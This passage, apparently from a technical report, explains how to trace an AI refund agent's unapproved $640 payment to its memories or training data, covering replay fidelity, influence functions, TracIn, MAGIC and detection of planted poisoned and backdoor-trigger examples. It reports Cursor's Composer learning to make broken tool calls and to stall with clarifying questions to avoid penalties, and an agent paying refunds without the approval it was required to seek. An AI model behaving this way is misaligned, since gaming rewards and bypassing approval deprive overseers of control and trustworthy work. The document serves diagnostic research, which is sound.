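|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run against a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run against a restored snapshot, started with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run against a restored snapshot that includes the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

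A stream of random numbers determined the tools' failures. The live run had used part of the stream before the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how much, so every restored copy began the stream from the start. The copies agreed with one another in 24 of 24 states but differed from the live run in 9 and 20. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected about 11 and 20 differences with unrelated streams, so using the same seed barely helped. Saving and restoring the stream's position removed every difference.

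(They had first used a single seed for all 24 states, with 18 and 24 differences. They chose the version with one seed per state as their main result after seeing both, but it is the less dramatic of the two.)

A developer who restored a snapshot several times and compared only the copies would have missed this problem. The comparison has to include a live run or a state rebuilt from the beginning.

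The final grade never differed in the comparisons, because the program kept trying until its calls succeeded. An investigator who checked only the grade would have concluded that the replay was perfect. A language model might respond differently to a failed call, for example by giving up or asking a supervisor, and then the missing position could change the outcome. The experiment didn't test this. It shows that snapshots with identical recorded contents can continue differently, but not how often this changes an agent's decisions. The repair also doesn't prove that the snapshot is complete, because another task might depend on something else it omits.

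In a smaller test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored database files in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Min and colleagues used. At first the restoration had no effect, because the running program still held the old databases in memory. No error appeared, and they found the problem only by checking the restored contents.

### What counts as the same run?

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) examined how the verdict on a replay depends on what the investigator compares. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by an agent using a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and reran the recorded code without letting a model make new choices.

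They replayed every run four times, for 284 attempts in all. Two attempts used the declared settings, including the random seed, and two also reset the random number generator to that seed before every step. A run counted as reproduced only if both attempts matched the archive.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
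| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap between 42 and 68 came from trivial differences in text. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was in the expiry details of a login token, a string that proves a program has logged in. When Liu and Lu let the remaining code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and test results as the archive. The other was too slow to finish and is the one missing from the last row. In four more runs, the text and test results matched but the databases differed, including in stored password-reset codes.

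Ignoring the printed text is safe only when the later actions are fixed. A live agent reads that text and might react to it.

Two versions of a run could also differ later even when their text and databases matched. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed every check under both settings and added a request for a password-reset code. Both versions gave the same reply but stored different data. The difference disappeared when both used the same random numbers.

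Liu and Lu also found that the run's 20 logins produced different tokens under the declared settings but the same token every time under the repeated resets. After one logout, a program using the first token could still change a playlist under the declared settings, but was refused under the repeated resets. The resets had reproduced more of the archive, but they had also linked the logins in a way that affected later actions. Liu and Lu present the resets as a controlled change, not as a faithful reconstruction of the original process.

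These cases show that discarding runs that fail to replay can skew a study. They were selected from one old version of one benchmark, so they don't show how common replay problems are. With the declared settings, the strict check passed all 41 runs with at most one login and only 1 of the 30 with more. It passed none of the 20 runs that used several apps. An investigator who kept only the successful replays would be studying the simpler runs. Liu and Lu did not test whether this would change which debugging method performed best.

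### Would this payment have happened anyway?

The customer in session 41 might ask whether the agent would have paid the $640 without the lesson. Because that question is about one event, answering it requires exact replay. The restored, unedited run has to reproduce the original step by step, and the edited run has to happen under the same random circumstances.

The manager is more likely to ask whether the lesson makes unapproved payments more common. Replay is accurate enough to answer this if the restored agent pays without asking at the same rate as the original agent would have, even if individual runs differ.

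Rates across runs put bounds on the probability that a single event depended on a memory. In the first section's example, the agent pays without asking in 90% of runs with the lesson and 30% without it. The lesson must make the difference in at least 60% of runs, because the rate falls by 60 points without it. It can make the difference in at most 70%, because the agent requests approval in only 70% of runs without the lesson. The payment in session 41 is one of the 90% that happen with the lesson, so the probability that it depended on the lesson is between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67% to 78%.

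With a weaker effect, the limits become almost useless. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the probability would be between 20% and 100%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the two rates but wouldn't narrow this range.

Exact replay is rarely possible with a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. The hosted sample is tiny, and they could not rule out that an intermediary had dropped the seed.

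### Replay certificates and unedited controls

A replay certificate measures how often restored, unedited runs agree with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a certificate suited to the type of claim being made. For exact replay, the certificate is the share of restored runs that match a live run step by step when both use the same random numbers. For a claim about rates, it is evidence that the restored and live rates differ by less than a margin chosen in advance.

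The shop can't obtain the second kind from session 41, which happened only once. It could instead save snapshots during new test sessions, let those sessions finish, and compare their outcomes with those of copies restored from the snapshots. It should also report how many restorations crashed, and plant a few changes to confirm that the check can detect them.

Even when a small test finds no disagreements, the true disagreement rate may be well above zero. With none in 24 independent trials, the rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

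Some differences between replays can be ignored. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose treating two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. They cite studies in which repeated agent runs diverged early but did not necessarily reach different results. For the refund agent, the wording of a polite reply may not matter, but the amount paid and the request for approval do. The shop should choose which properties to compare before it sees the replays. Checking only the final outcome could miss differences that affect later sessions.

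The unedited control runs described earlier are still needed alongside the certificate. If a restored copy has an expired login, both the edited and unedited runs will have it, and comparing them may still show the edit's effect in that damaged state. The certificate tests whether the restored state resembles the one in which the original agent acted.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in the agent studies they examined. In Min and colleagues' study of summaries, for instance, a hash confirmed that both groups had repeated the same recorded code, but nobody checked whether the code had led to the same state. Small tests of AppWorld suggest that it probably did.

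### Sharing random numbers

Using the same random numbers for the edited and unedited runs can make a comparison more precise. If X and Y are the two outcomes, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When the same luck pushes both outcomes in the same direction, the covariance is positive and the comparison needs fewer runs.

With language models, this advantage tends to fade soon after the edit. Removing the lesson changes the probabilities of the next token. The same random numbers may still pick the same tokens for a while, but eventually one picks a different token and the texts diverge. The fiftieth number might then determine whether the agent calls the refund tool in one run and where it puts a comma in the other. If one run has an extra token, all its later random numbers also no longer line up with the same positions in the other run's text.

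When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran whole episodes on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls no longer matched the recorded sequence, which left only about one call per episode to compare.

Using the same random numbers in both runs also doesn't settle what would have happened in a single run, because the answer can depend on the arbitrary order in which the software lists the agent's options. Suppose that with a certain note the agent pays half the time and asks half the time, and that without it the agent pays half the time and refuses half the time. If the software lists the options as pay, ask, refuse, every random number that produced a payment with the note still produces one without it. If it lists them as ask, pay, refuse, every random number that produced a payment with the note produces a refusal without it. The order doesn't change the rates, but it determines whether the note made no difference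 to any payment or was necessary for all of them.

Sharing random numbers between the runs works better for the environment. The shop can give each event its own random number, so that the third call to the ticket system fails in both runs or in neither, no matter how many tokens the agent wrote before it. Once the texts have diverged, sharing no longer makes the measured rates more precise, but it doesn't bias them as long as each pair of runs gets a fresh seed.

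### How many runs are enough?

For independent runs, the number needed in each group to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

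Distinguishing a 10% rate of bad outcomes from a 30% rate takes about 62 runs per group, since p̄ is 0.20 and the formula gives 2.46 / 0.04. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 685, because the difference is a quarter as large and the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. The lesson's effect, a drop from 90% to 30%, is large enough that about 10 runs per group would be sufficient.

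Runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so they are not fully independent evidence about how an agent behaves across tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned an experiment with 288 saved states from 144 tasks, each run three times in each condition. They estimate that the resulting 864 runs per condition are worth only 400 to 550 independent ones. The smallest effect they could reliably detect would be 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft of their plan put it at 4 to 5.

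### Testing 200 memories one at a time

Suppose the shop's agent has 200 stored memories and makes unapproved payments in 30% of runs. The shop wants to find any memory whose removal would lower that rate to 10%. It needs 62 runs without each memory and 62 unedited runs for comparison, about 12,500 in total. If the starting rate is 15% instead, detecting a fall to 10% takes nearly 138,000 runs. At an assumed 50 cents per run, the two searches would cost about $6,200 and $69,000.

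Most of the flagged memories would also be false alarms. If five of the 200 memories have a 20-point effect and the other 195 have none, the shop can expect to find four of the five. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it can also expect to flag about ten of the 195.

Using the same 62 unedited runs for every comparison adds another risk. If they happen to include unusually many bad outcomes, many harmless memories will seem responsible at once. This group is therefore worth making much larger than the others.

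The problem is worse with a single re-run per memory, as in MemAudit's published procedure. In the earlier example, the unedited agent repeated the harm in 80% of re-runs, so removing an irrelevant memory would appear to prevent the harm 20% of the time. For one harmful event, testing 200 irrelevant memories would produce about 40 false leads.

A strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each memory is then tested at 0.025%, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search is at most 5%. With this correction, detecting a fall from 30% to 10% takes about 160 runs per group, or 32,000 in total.

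Retesting takes fewer runs. The shop can run the first search as before and then retest only the 14 or so flagged memories, with 62 fresh runs for each and 62 new unedited runs, which adds about 930 runs. On average, three of the five real causes would pass both rounds, along with one false alarm for every two such searches. The shop should estimate each effect from the second round alone, because some memories passed the first round by luck.

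## How is a change in the weights traced to particular inputs?

If the shop's agent still pays the $640 at once when its memory store is empty, the shop should look at the training it ran after session 30. Suppose it trained the model on 2,000 conversations that customers had rated highly. The weights now hold the effects of all 2,000 conversations mixed together.

The direct method of training-data attribution is to return to the earlier weights, train again without one conversation and compare the two models. Testing every conversation this way takes thousands of training runs, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result with less computation.

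### Agents that learn from their users

Two detailed public accounts of training on live use come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's actions more likely if high rewards follow them. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then positive only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Jain calls this approach unusual, since most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers.

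Cursor later did the same with Composer, a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result, and releases it if nothing has got much worse.

Composer learned two bad behaviors this way. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second behavior when monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

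In both cases, Cursor fixed the problem by changing a rule that applied to every session. An investigator who asked which sessions had taught Composer to ask questions would probably get a long list of ordinary ones, each with a tiny effect. The list might help someone notice the faulty rule, but removing a few of those sessions from training would not have solved the problem.

To trace a behaviour to particular sessions, a company in Cursor's position would have to keep:

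- the weights before each update, with the internal state of the software that computes the updates;
- the full text of each session and the version of the model that produced it;
- the reward each session received and the rule that assigned it;
- the sessions it left out of training;
- the order in which training used the sessions, how it grouped them, and the random seeds.

The sessions left out matter because they included Composer's broken tool calls. Neither of Cursor's accounts describes an attempt to trace a behaviour to individual sessions. Most of the evidence on attribution comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on a fixed set of examples. The next section covers live training, which is more complicated because each version of the model helps produce the next version's training data.

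### Retraining without the example

Let m be the behaviour of interest, such as the rate at which the agent pays without asking, and let D be the training data. The leave-one-out effect of a conversation z is then

effect of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z).

This has the same form as the effect of a stored note, except that each comparison requires another training run. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible for this reason. A shop with 2,000 conversations and a small model might manage a few dozen runs, enough to test some suspected conversations but not all 2,000.

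Training processes examples in small groups, called batches, and updates the model's weights after each batch. If the shop deletes the conversation from the file, every later conversation moves up one place and some end up in different batches, which could also change the weights. The shop can avoid this by keeping the conversation in its place and multiplying its contribution to the update by zero.

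### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the trained model alone. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, the idea comes from robust statistics, where it measures how an infinitesimal change in one data point's weight affects an estimate. For a model with weights θ trained on N examples, the predicted change in m when the developer removes example k is

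change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ).

Here ℓₖ is the loss on example k, which is higher the worse the model predicts that example. Its gradient, ∇ℓₖ(θ), gives the direction in the weights that would raise this loss fastest. Training on the example pushes the weights the opposite way, so without it they move in the gradient's direction. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the examples. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a movement of the weights, which is smaller in directions where the curvature is higher. ∇m(θ) then converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

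The formula works only for measures of behaviour that vary smoothly with the weights, which a count of unapproved payments does not. Researchers therefore often use the log-probability that the model gives to a set of recorded responses. This is only an approximate substitute, because a response can become more probable without the agent choosing it more often.

### A calculation by hand

One of the simplest trained models has a single weight θ, which training sets to minimise the average of ½(θ − x)² over a few numbers x. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the best θ is their mean, 4. Without the 9 it would be 1.5, so the true effect of removing the 9 is −2.5.

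For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on the 9 is θ − 9 = −5. The curvature is 1, and ∇m is also 1 because the measured behaviour is θ itself. With N = 3, the formula gives −5/3, or −1.67. The estimate has the right sign, but its magnitude is a third too small.

Reducing the weight of the 9 in two steps shows where the rest went:

| Weight given to the 9 | Actual mean | Influence estimate |
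|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ½ | 3 | 3.17 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.33 |

Removing the first half of the 9's weight moves the mean by 1, and removing the second half moves it by 1.5. As the 9 loses weight, the 1 and the 2 make up more of the total weight, so each further cut has a larger effect. The influence function takes the slope at full weight and extends it in a straight line to zero weight.

Written out, the true change is −5/(N − 1) and the estimate is −5/N. With 2,000 numbers the two would be almost the same, so this particular error hardly matters for one conversation among many. It comes back when someone removes a large share of the data at once. In this simple model, the estimate for removing a tenth of the examples together would be 10% too small. (A later section covers other effects that belong to groups.)

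Language models add larger errors. The derivation assumes that training finds the single best set of weights, but a neural network has many good solutions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for a large model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have still applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate a more exact method when training runs for long enough, which may help explain why the estimates are useful at all.

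### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions can't distinguish an example's effect during the original training from its effect during fine-tuning. A team needs that distinction to attribute a problem to a recent update.

TracIn looks at the weights during training as well. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe it as a sum of gradient dot products across checkpoints. When training takes a step on example z, the weights move against the gradient of z's loss. If the gradient for some test response points the same way, the same step also makes that response more likely. TracIn measures this overlap at each saved checkpoint t and adds up the results:

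score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ_z(θₜ) · ∇ℓ_test(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The method needs no Hessian, but it also ignores what later training does to the effect of an earlier step.

A second small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained on the numbers 9, 2 and 1 in that order, moving halfway towards each. It goes to 4.5, then 3.25, then 2.125. If training skips the 9, the weight ends at 1. The 9 moved the weight by 4.5 when it appeared, but only 1.125 of that is left at the end, because each later step halved it. TracIn adds up the steps, so it would credit the 9 with the full 4.5. If the 9 comes last instead, the weight ends at 5 with it and 1 without it, so its effect is 4.

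Unrolled differentiation accounts for this fading. It applies the chain rule through every update to calculate how the final weights respond to a small change in an example's weight in the loss. In the one-weight case, each later step multiplies the example's remaining effect by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. With η = 0.5 and h = 1, this factor is 1/2, which matches the halving above.

*MAGIC* (2025) does this for large models. It starts from the measured behaviour and works backwards through the run, which gives the derivative for every training example in one pass. Working forwards would require following each example's effect separately. Together, these derivatives are called the metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one measured behaviour.

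MAGIC still makes a straight-line prediction, so it would also give −1.67 for the 9 in the first calculation, but it gets the slope right while other methods approximate it. To do this, it needs the model's actual starting weights and the actual order of the data, and a small change in the weight given to an example must lead to a small, smooth change in the trained model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether MAGIC's predictions hold depends on how the developer set up the training. A developer that didn't plan for attribution might have an unsuitable training run even if it had kept every record.

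### Comparing activity inside the model

Another group of methods compares the model's activations when it processes a training example with its activations when it shows the behaviour. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. Similar activations often go with similar meaning or behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri use this to study preference training, in which each example contains a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. They run both responses through the model from before this training and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is the direction in which the example should push the model. They do the same with a bad response from the trained model and a good one from the earlier model, then rank the examples by how closely the two directions match.

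*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes RepT, a method that scores a training example's influence on a bad response by their similarity on two measures combined. The first is the activation at the end of the prompt, which reflects how the model has processed the prompt. The second is the gradient at the first word of the response, which indicates how the activations would have to change to produce it.

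These methods take little compute, but they don't directly estimate what would happen without the example. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), they assume that an example is influential if it lies close to the model's output in some space of features. But a conversation about refunds could closely resemble the $640 payment and still have taught the model nothing new.

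### Finding planted examples

Researchers judge an attribution method by whether it finds examples they planted, whether it predicts how the model behaves after retraining on different data, and whether changing the examples it picks changes the model's behaviour. A method that passes one of these tests may fail the others.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 250 planted harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones. This raised the models' rates of harmful responses, which had ranged from 0.5% to 11.4%, to at least 99%. They then used each method to rank all 5,000 examples by their influence on a harmful response. The table shows the percentage of each method's top 250 examples that were planted. A random ranking would average 5%.

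| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10.0% | 10.7% | 23.1% |
| TracIn (better of two versions) | 18.8% | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| LESS, a gradient method adapted to fine-tuning | 24.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| RepT | 98.8% | 96.6% | 99.2% |

LESS did better at the top of its list, where more than 90% of the first ten examples were planted. In a second test, the planted examples taught the models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. RepT again found nearly all of them, while the other methods scored 4% to 8%.

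RepT clearly solves this task, but the task suits it because the harmful examples stood out from a set of ordinary instructions and resembled the harmful test prompts. In the trigger test, the planted examples contained the same trigger as the test prompts, so a simple text search might also have found them once someone knew the trigger.

Treating the planted examples as the right answer is also a problem, because removing any one of the 250 would probably have made almost no difference, as with the memory stores that held many similar planted entries. Even a method that estimated each leave-one-out effect perfectly would have had little basis for identifying them. The influence functions' low scores show that they are poor at finding this kind of data, but not necessarily that they are poor at predicting the results of retraining.

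### Predicting what retraining will do

MAGIC has the best reported results for predicting how retraining without some of the data would change a model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes MAGIC's predictions as near-perfect. These predictions are for retraining with the same starting weights and the same order of data.

Approximate influence functions did much worse in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). The study used them to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted those examples or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same base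 with the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the selected examples was no more effective than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes the behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Using other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table covers the examples that should have encouraged refusal most. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.84 on HarmBench and 0.79 on WildJailbreak.

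| Change to the examples | Expected effect | HarmBench: selected / random | WildJailbreak: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled in weight | Safer | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Deleted | Less safe | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Safer | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Rewritten to comply | Less safe | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.35 |

Doubling the examples that should have made the model safer left it slightly less safe on both tests. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, which is a poor result for a method meant to find the most influential data.

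The formula itself may not have caused the failure. It predicts the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but deleting the example is a large change. Luo and colleagues also had to approximate the Hessian, and they ranked the examples by the log-probability of sample responses rather than by the behaviour they later measured. The experiment doesn't show which of these was the cause.

### Changing the behaviour by changing the data

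Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. When Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the responses with ones that complied, the HarmBench score fell from 0.84 to 0.42. Doing the same to random examples lowered it only to 0.63, so changing the responses mattered more in the examples the ranking had selected. On WildJailbreak, however, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting selected ones. Rewriting the examples to refuse had the side effect of lowering the model's score on XSTest, which checks that a model doesn't turn down harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

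Rewriting a conversation has the same drawback for an investigation as the healed histories described earlier. If the shop's agent asks for approval after being retrained on a corrected conversation, that doesn't show that the original conversation taught it to stop asking.

Xiao and Aranguri give better evidence of a cause, because they studied a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B usually refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The model almost never did this before its preference training, which used 378,341 pairs of responses. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs, removed those at the top, and repeated the preference training from the earlier weights. Without any removal, 7.6% of responses to 120 such requests were harmful. After removal the figures were:

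| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| A language model's ratings of toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The selected pairs clearly contributed to the fault. Random removals left the rate between 6.7% and 8.2%, and almost every selected removal brought it well below that range. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because the published intervals reflect differences between test prompts, not between training runs, and the three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points.

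Rating the responses for toxicity worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. This makes sense because the problem was easy to see in the text. Xiao and Aranguri found that in the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response often complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. One advantage of activations was price. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the ratings. Activations may also be more useful for faults that are harder to see in the text, but this experiment didn't test that.

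Xiao and Aranguri also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs. This lowered the harmful rate to 1.7%, their best result from changing individual pairs. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so nearly half of the improvement could come from disrupting the preference training in general rather than from choosing the right pairs.

It isn't clear why deletion worked here but not for Luo and colleagues. The amount of data doesn't explain it, since removing 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the total, halved the harmful rate with two of the methods. One possible reason is that OLMo 2's fault came from a limited number of mislabelled pairs, whereas abstaining and refusing are broad habits supported by many examples and by the original training. Deletion might therefore work if the shop's agent learned to skip approval from a few dozen conversations,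 but it probably wouldn't if nearly every highly rated conversation rewarded speed.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026), a smaller study, also removed individual examples. It simulated one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how the step changed the features linked to refusal. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points. However, the simple model of refusal used to score the examples was weak. On one set of harmful prompts, it predicted 67.3% of refusal decisions correctly, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common decision.

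### Do the methods agree?

An investigator who uses two methods might hope that both identify the same conversations. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models on five datasets. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

In one test, one method's scores were used to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The full rankings from gradients and from embeddings had negligible correlations.

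The study doesn't test which method is right. Agreement between methods wouldn't prove them right either, since two gradient methods can share the same error. Disagreement matters when someone has to take the blame. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a person could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The shop should therefore pick its method before seeing the rankings and check the result by retraining.

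### When the random seed matters more than the example

Retraining also has a weakness, since two runs on identical data can give different models. The random seed determines the order of the examples and any random starting values. Changing the seed affects every training step, while removing one conversation out of 2,000 directly affects only the steps that used it.

The one-weight calculation shows the same thing. With the order 9, 2, 1 the weight ends at 2.125, and with the order 2, 1, 9 it ends at 5, so the order alone makes a difference of 2.875. Removing the 2 raises the result by 0.625 in the first order and lowers it by 0.25 in the second. Its effect is smaller than the effect of changing the order, and its direction depends on the order. *f-INE* (2025) reports a similar problem in real attribution methods. Influence functions, TracIn and the related method TRAK all gave inconsistent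 scores when the training data came in a different order.

Suppose the share of unapproved payments at the shop varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and removing one conversation changes the average by half a point. The shop would need about 1,570 runs with the conversation and as many without it to detect that change reliably. If removing a group of 100 conversations changed the average by 10 points, a handful of runs with the group and a handful without it would be enough.

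Fixing the seed makes the comparison exact for one run, but the answer may not hold for the next. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose instead to treat the result of training as a distribution over runs. Let X be the measured behaviour of a model trained on all the data and Y the same measurement after removing an example, each varying with the seed. They then compare the two distributions in several ways:

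- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y), is the difference between the averages;
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X), shows whether removing the example makes training more or less predictable;
- Wasserstein influence measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other, so it can detect changes in shape as well as in the average.

In the one-weight example, the six possible orders give results from 2.125 to 5.125, with an average of 3.5 and a variance of 1.39. Without the 2, the two possible orders give 2.75 and 4.75, so the average rises to 3.75 and the variance falls to 1. The mean influence is −0.25 and the variance influence is −0.39.

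These measures can single out different examples. In an artificial problem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues constructed, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the results of training much more uncertain. An investigator who looked only at averages would have missed the second data point.

To estimate the distributions without retraining for every example, the method trains the model several times on the full data and uses unrolled differentiation to predict how each of those models would have differed without the example. In a test on a small dataset about concrete, the predicted distribution was closer to the results of actual retraining than the original distribution was. The other demonstrations were also small, including one on images of handwritten digits, so it isn't clear how well the method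 would work for a language-model agent's behaviour.

As with replays, answering a question about the $640 payment itself requires exact records, in this case the starting weights and the order of the data. The decision whether to keep training on highly rated conversations depends on the distribution of results across training runs, because the next run will use a different order.

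## What if earlier inputs shaped the later ones?

Retraining a model without one conversation normally leaves the other conversations unchanged. This makes sense for a fixed set of training examples, but the refund agent's later conversations depend partly on what it did in earlier ones. If it had acted differently in session 5, the supervisor might have written something else, and the shop would have stored and trained on different text. An investigator who changes one past input therefore has to decide whether to change the later ones too.

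### A mistake that made the agent more careful

Suppose the shop rates the agent's caution from 0 to 10, and the agent starts at 5. In session 5 it pays a $580 refund without asking, and the customer is delighted. The agent saves a note about this, which lowers its caution by 2. The next day a supervisor notices the payment and tells the agent always to ask before paying refunds above $500, an instruction the supervisor would not have sent without the mistake. The agent stores this correction too, and its caution rises by 4, to 7.

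| History | Final caution |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 5 − 2 + 4 = 7 |
| Mistake removed, correction kept | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Mistake removed, later events free to change | 5 |

Fixed-log replay measures the direct effect described in the first section. It compares 7 with 9, so the mistake lowered the agent's caution by 2. Recollection measures the total effect, which here has the opposite sign. It compares 7 with 5, so the mistake raised the agent's caution by 2.

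As before, a technician deciding whether to delete the note needs the direct effect, and a manager asking what the mistake did overall needs the total effect. The +2 doesn't mean that mistakes are a good way to train the agent, since giving the same instruction in advance might have brought its caution to 9.

The 9 also rests on the assumption that the correction works equally well in a history without the mistake. If the supervisor wrote "you paid $580 yesterday without asking", an agent with no record of that payment might ignore the message or go looking for the payment. In a long fixed-log replay, many later messages may refer to events that didn't happen in the replayed history.

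### Re-running part of a history

Methods for repairing an agent's memory often fall between fixed-log replay and recollection. Yao and colleagues' software records which prompts, plans and summaries each piece of information went into. To remove an item, it restores the checkpoint from before the item first entered and lets the agent redo the rest. Tools that only read information run again on a saved copy of the environment or return their recorded answers. Tools with real consequences run in a shadow copy, so that a refund doesn't go out twice. The agent therefore writes new summaries and plans, but messages from people stay as recorded, including the supervisor's correction in the example.

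*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a stricter rule for tool results: if an action is no longer valid, the software also stops using the observation that the action produced. The software re-runs the steps that depended on a faulty memory, in their original order, and has the agent write new memories along the way.

Applying this rule to people would mean discarding the supervisor's correction, because the payment that prompted it is gone. The investigator would then need to know what the supervisor would have written instead, if anything. Unlike a tool, which can answer a new call, the supervisor can't go through that week again without the mistake.

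### The same choice for weights

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies this problem for a model that learns from its own interactions. In each round, the model acts, observes what happens and updates itself. Each interaction has a learning weight, normally 1. If the weight is 0, the model still observes the interaction but doesn't learn from it.

Rege defines two effects of changing the weight of one interaction. For the replay effect, the changed learner goes through the later interactions exactly as recorded. For the interventional effect, which is a form of re-collection, the history stays fixed up to and including the chosen interaction, and the changed learner then acts for itself and collects new data.

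Setting the weight to 0, though, corresponds to "read but not learned from" in the first section, whereas the 5 in the table came from "never happened". The $580 payment is still in the history, so a supervisor reacting to it would still write, and both of Rege's effects would be −2. The two effects differ only if the later inputs depend on how the agent behaves after learning from the mistake.

In a slightly different version of the example, the shop trains the agent on session 5 overnight, which lowers its caution to 3. The supervisor never notices the $580 payment, but she watches the agent the next day and is more likely to correct it if it seems careless.

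| | Agent learns from session 5 | Agent doesn't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
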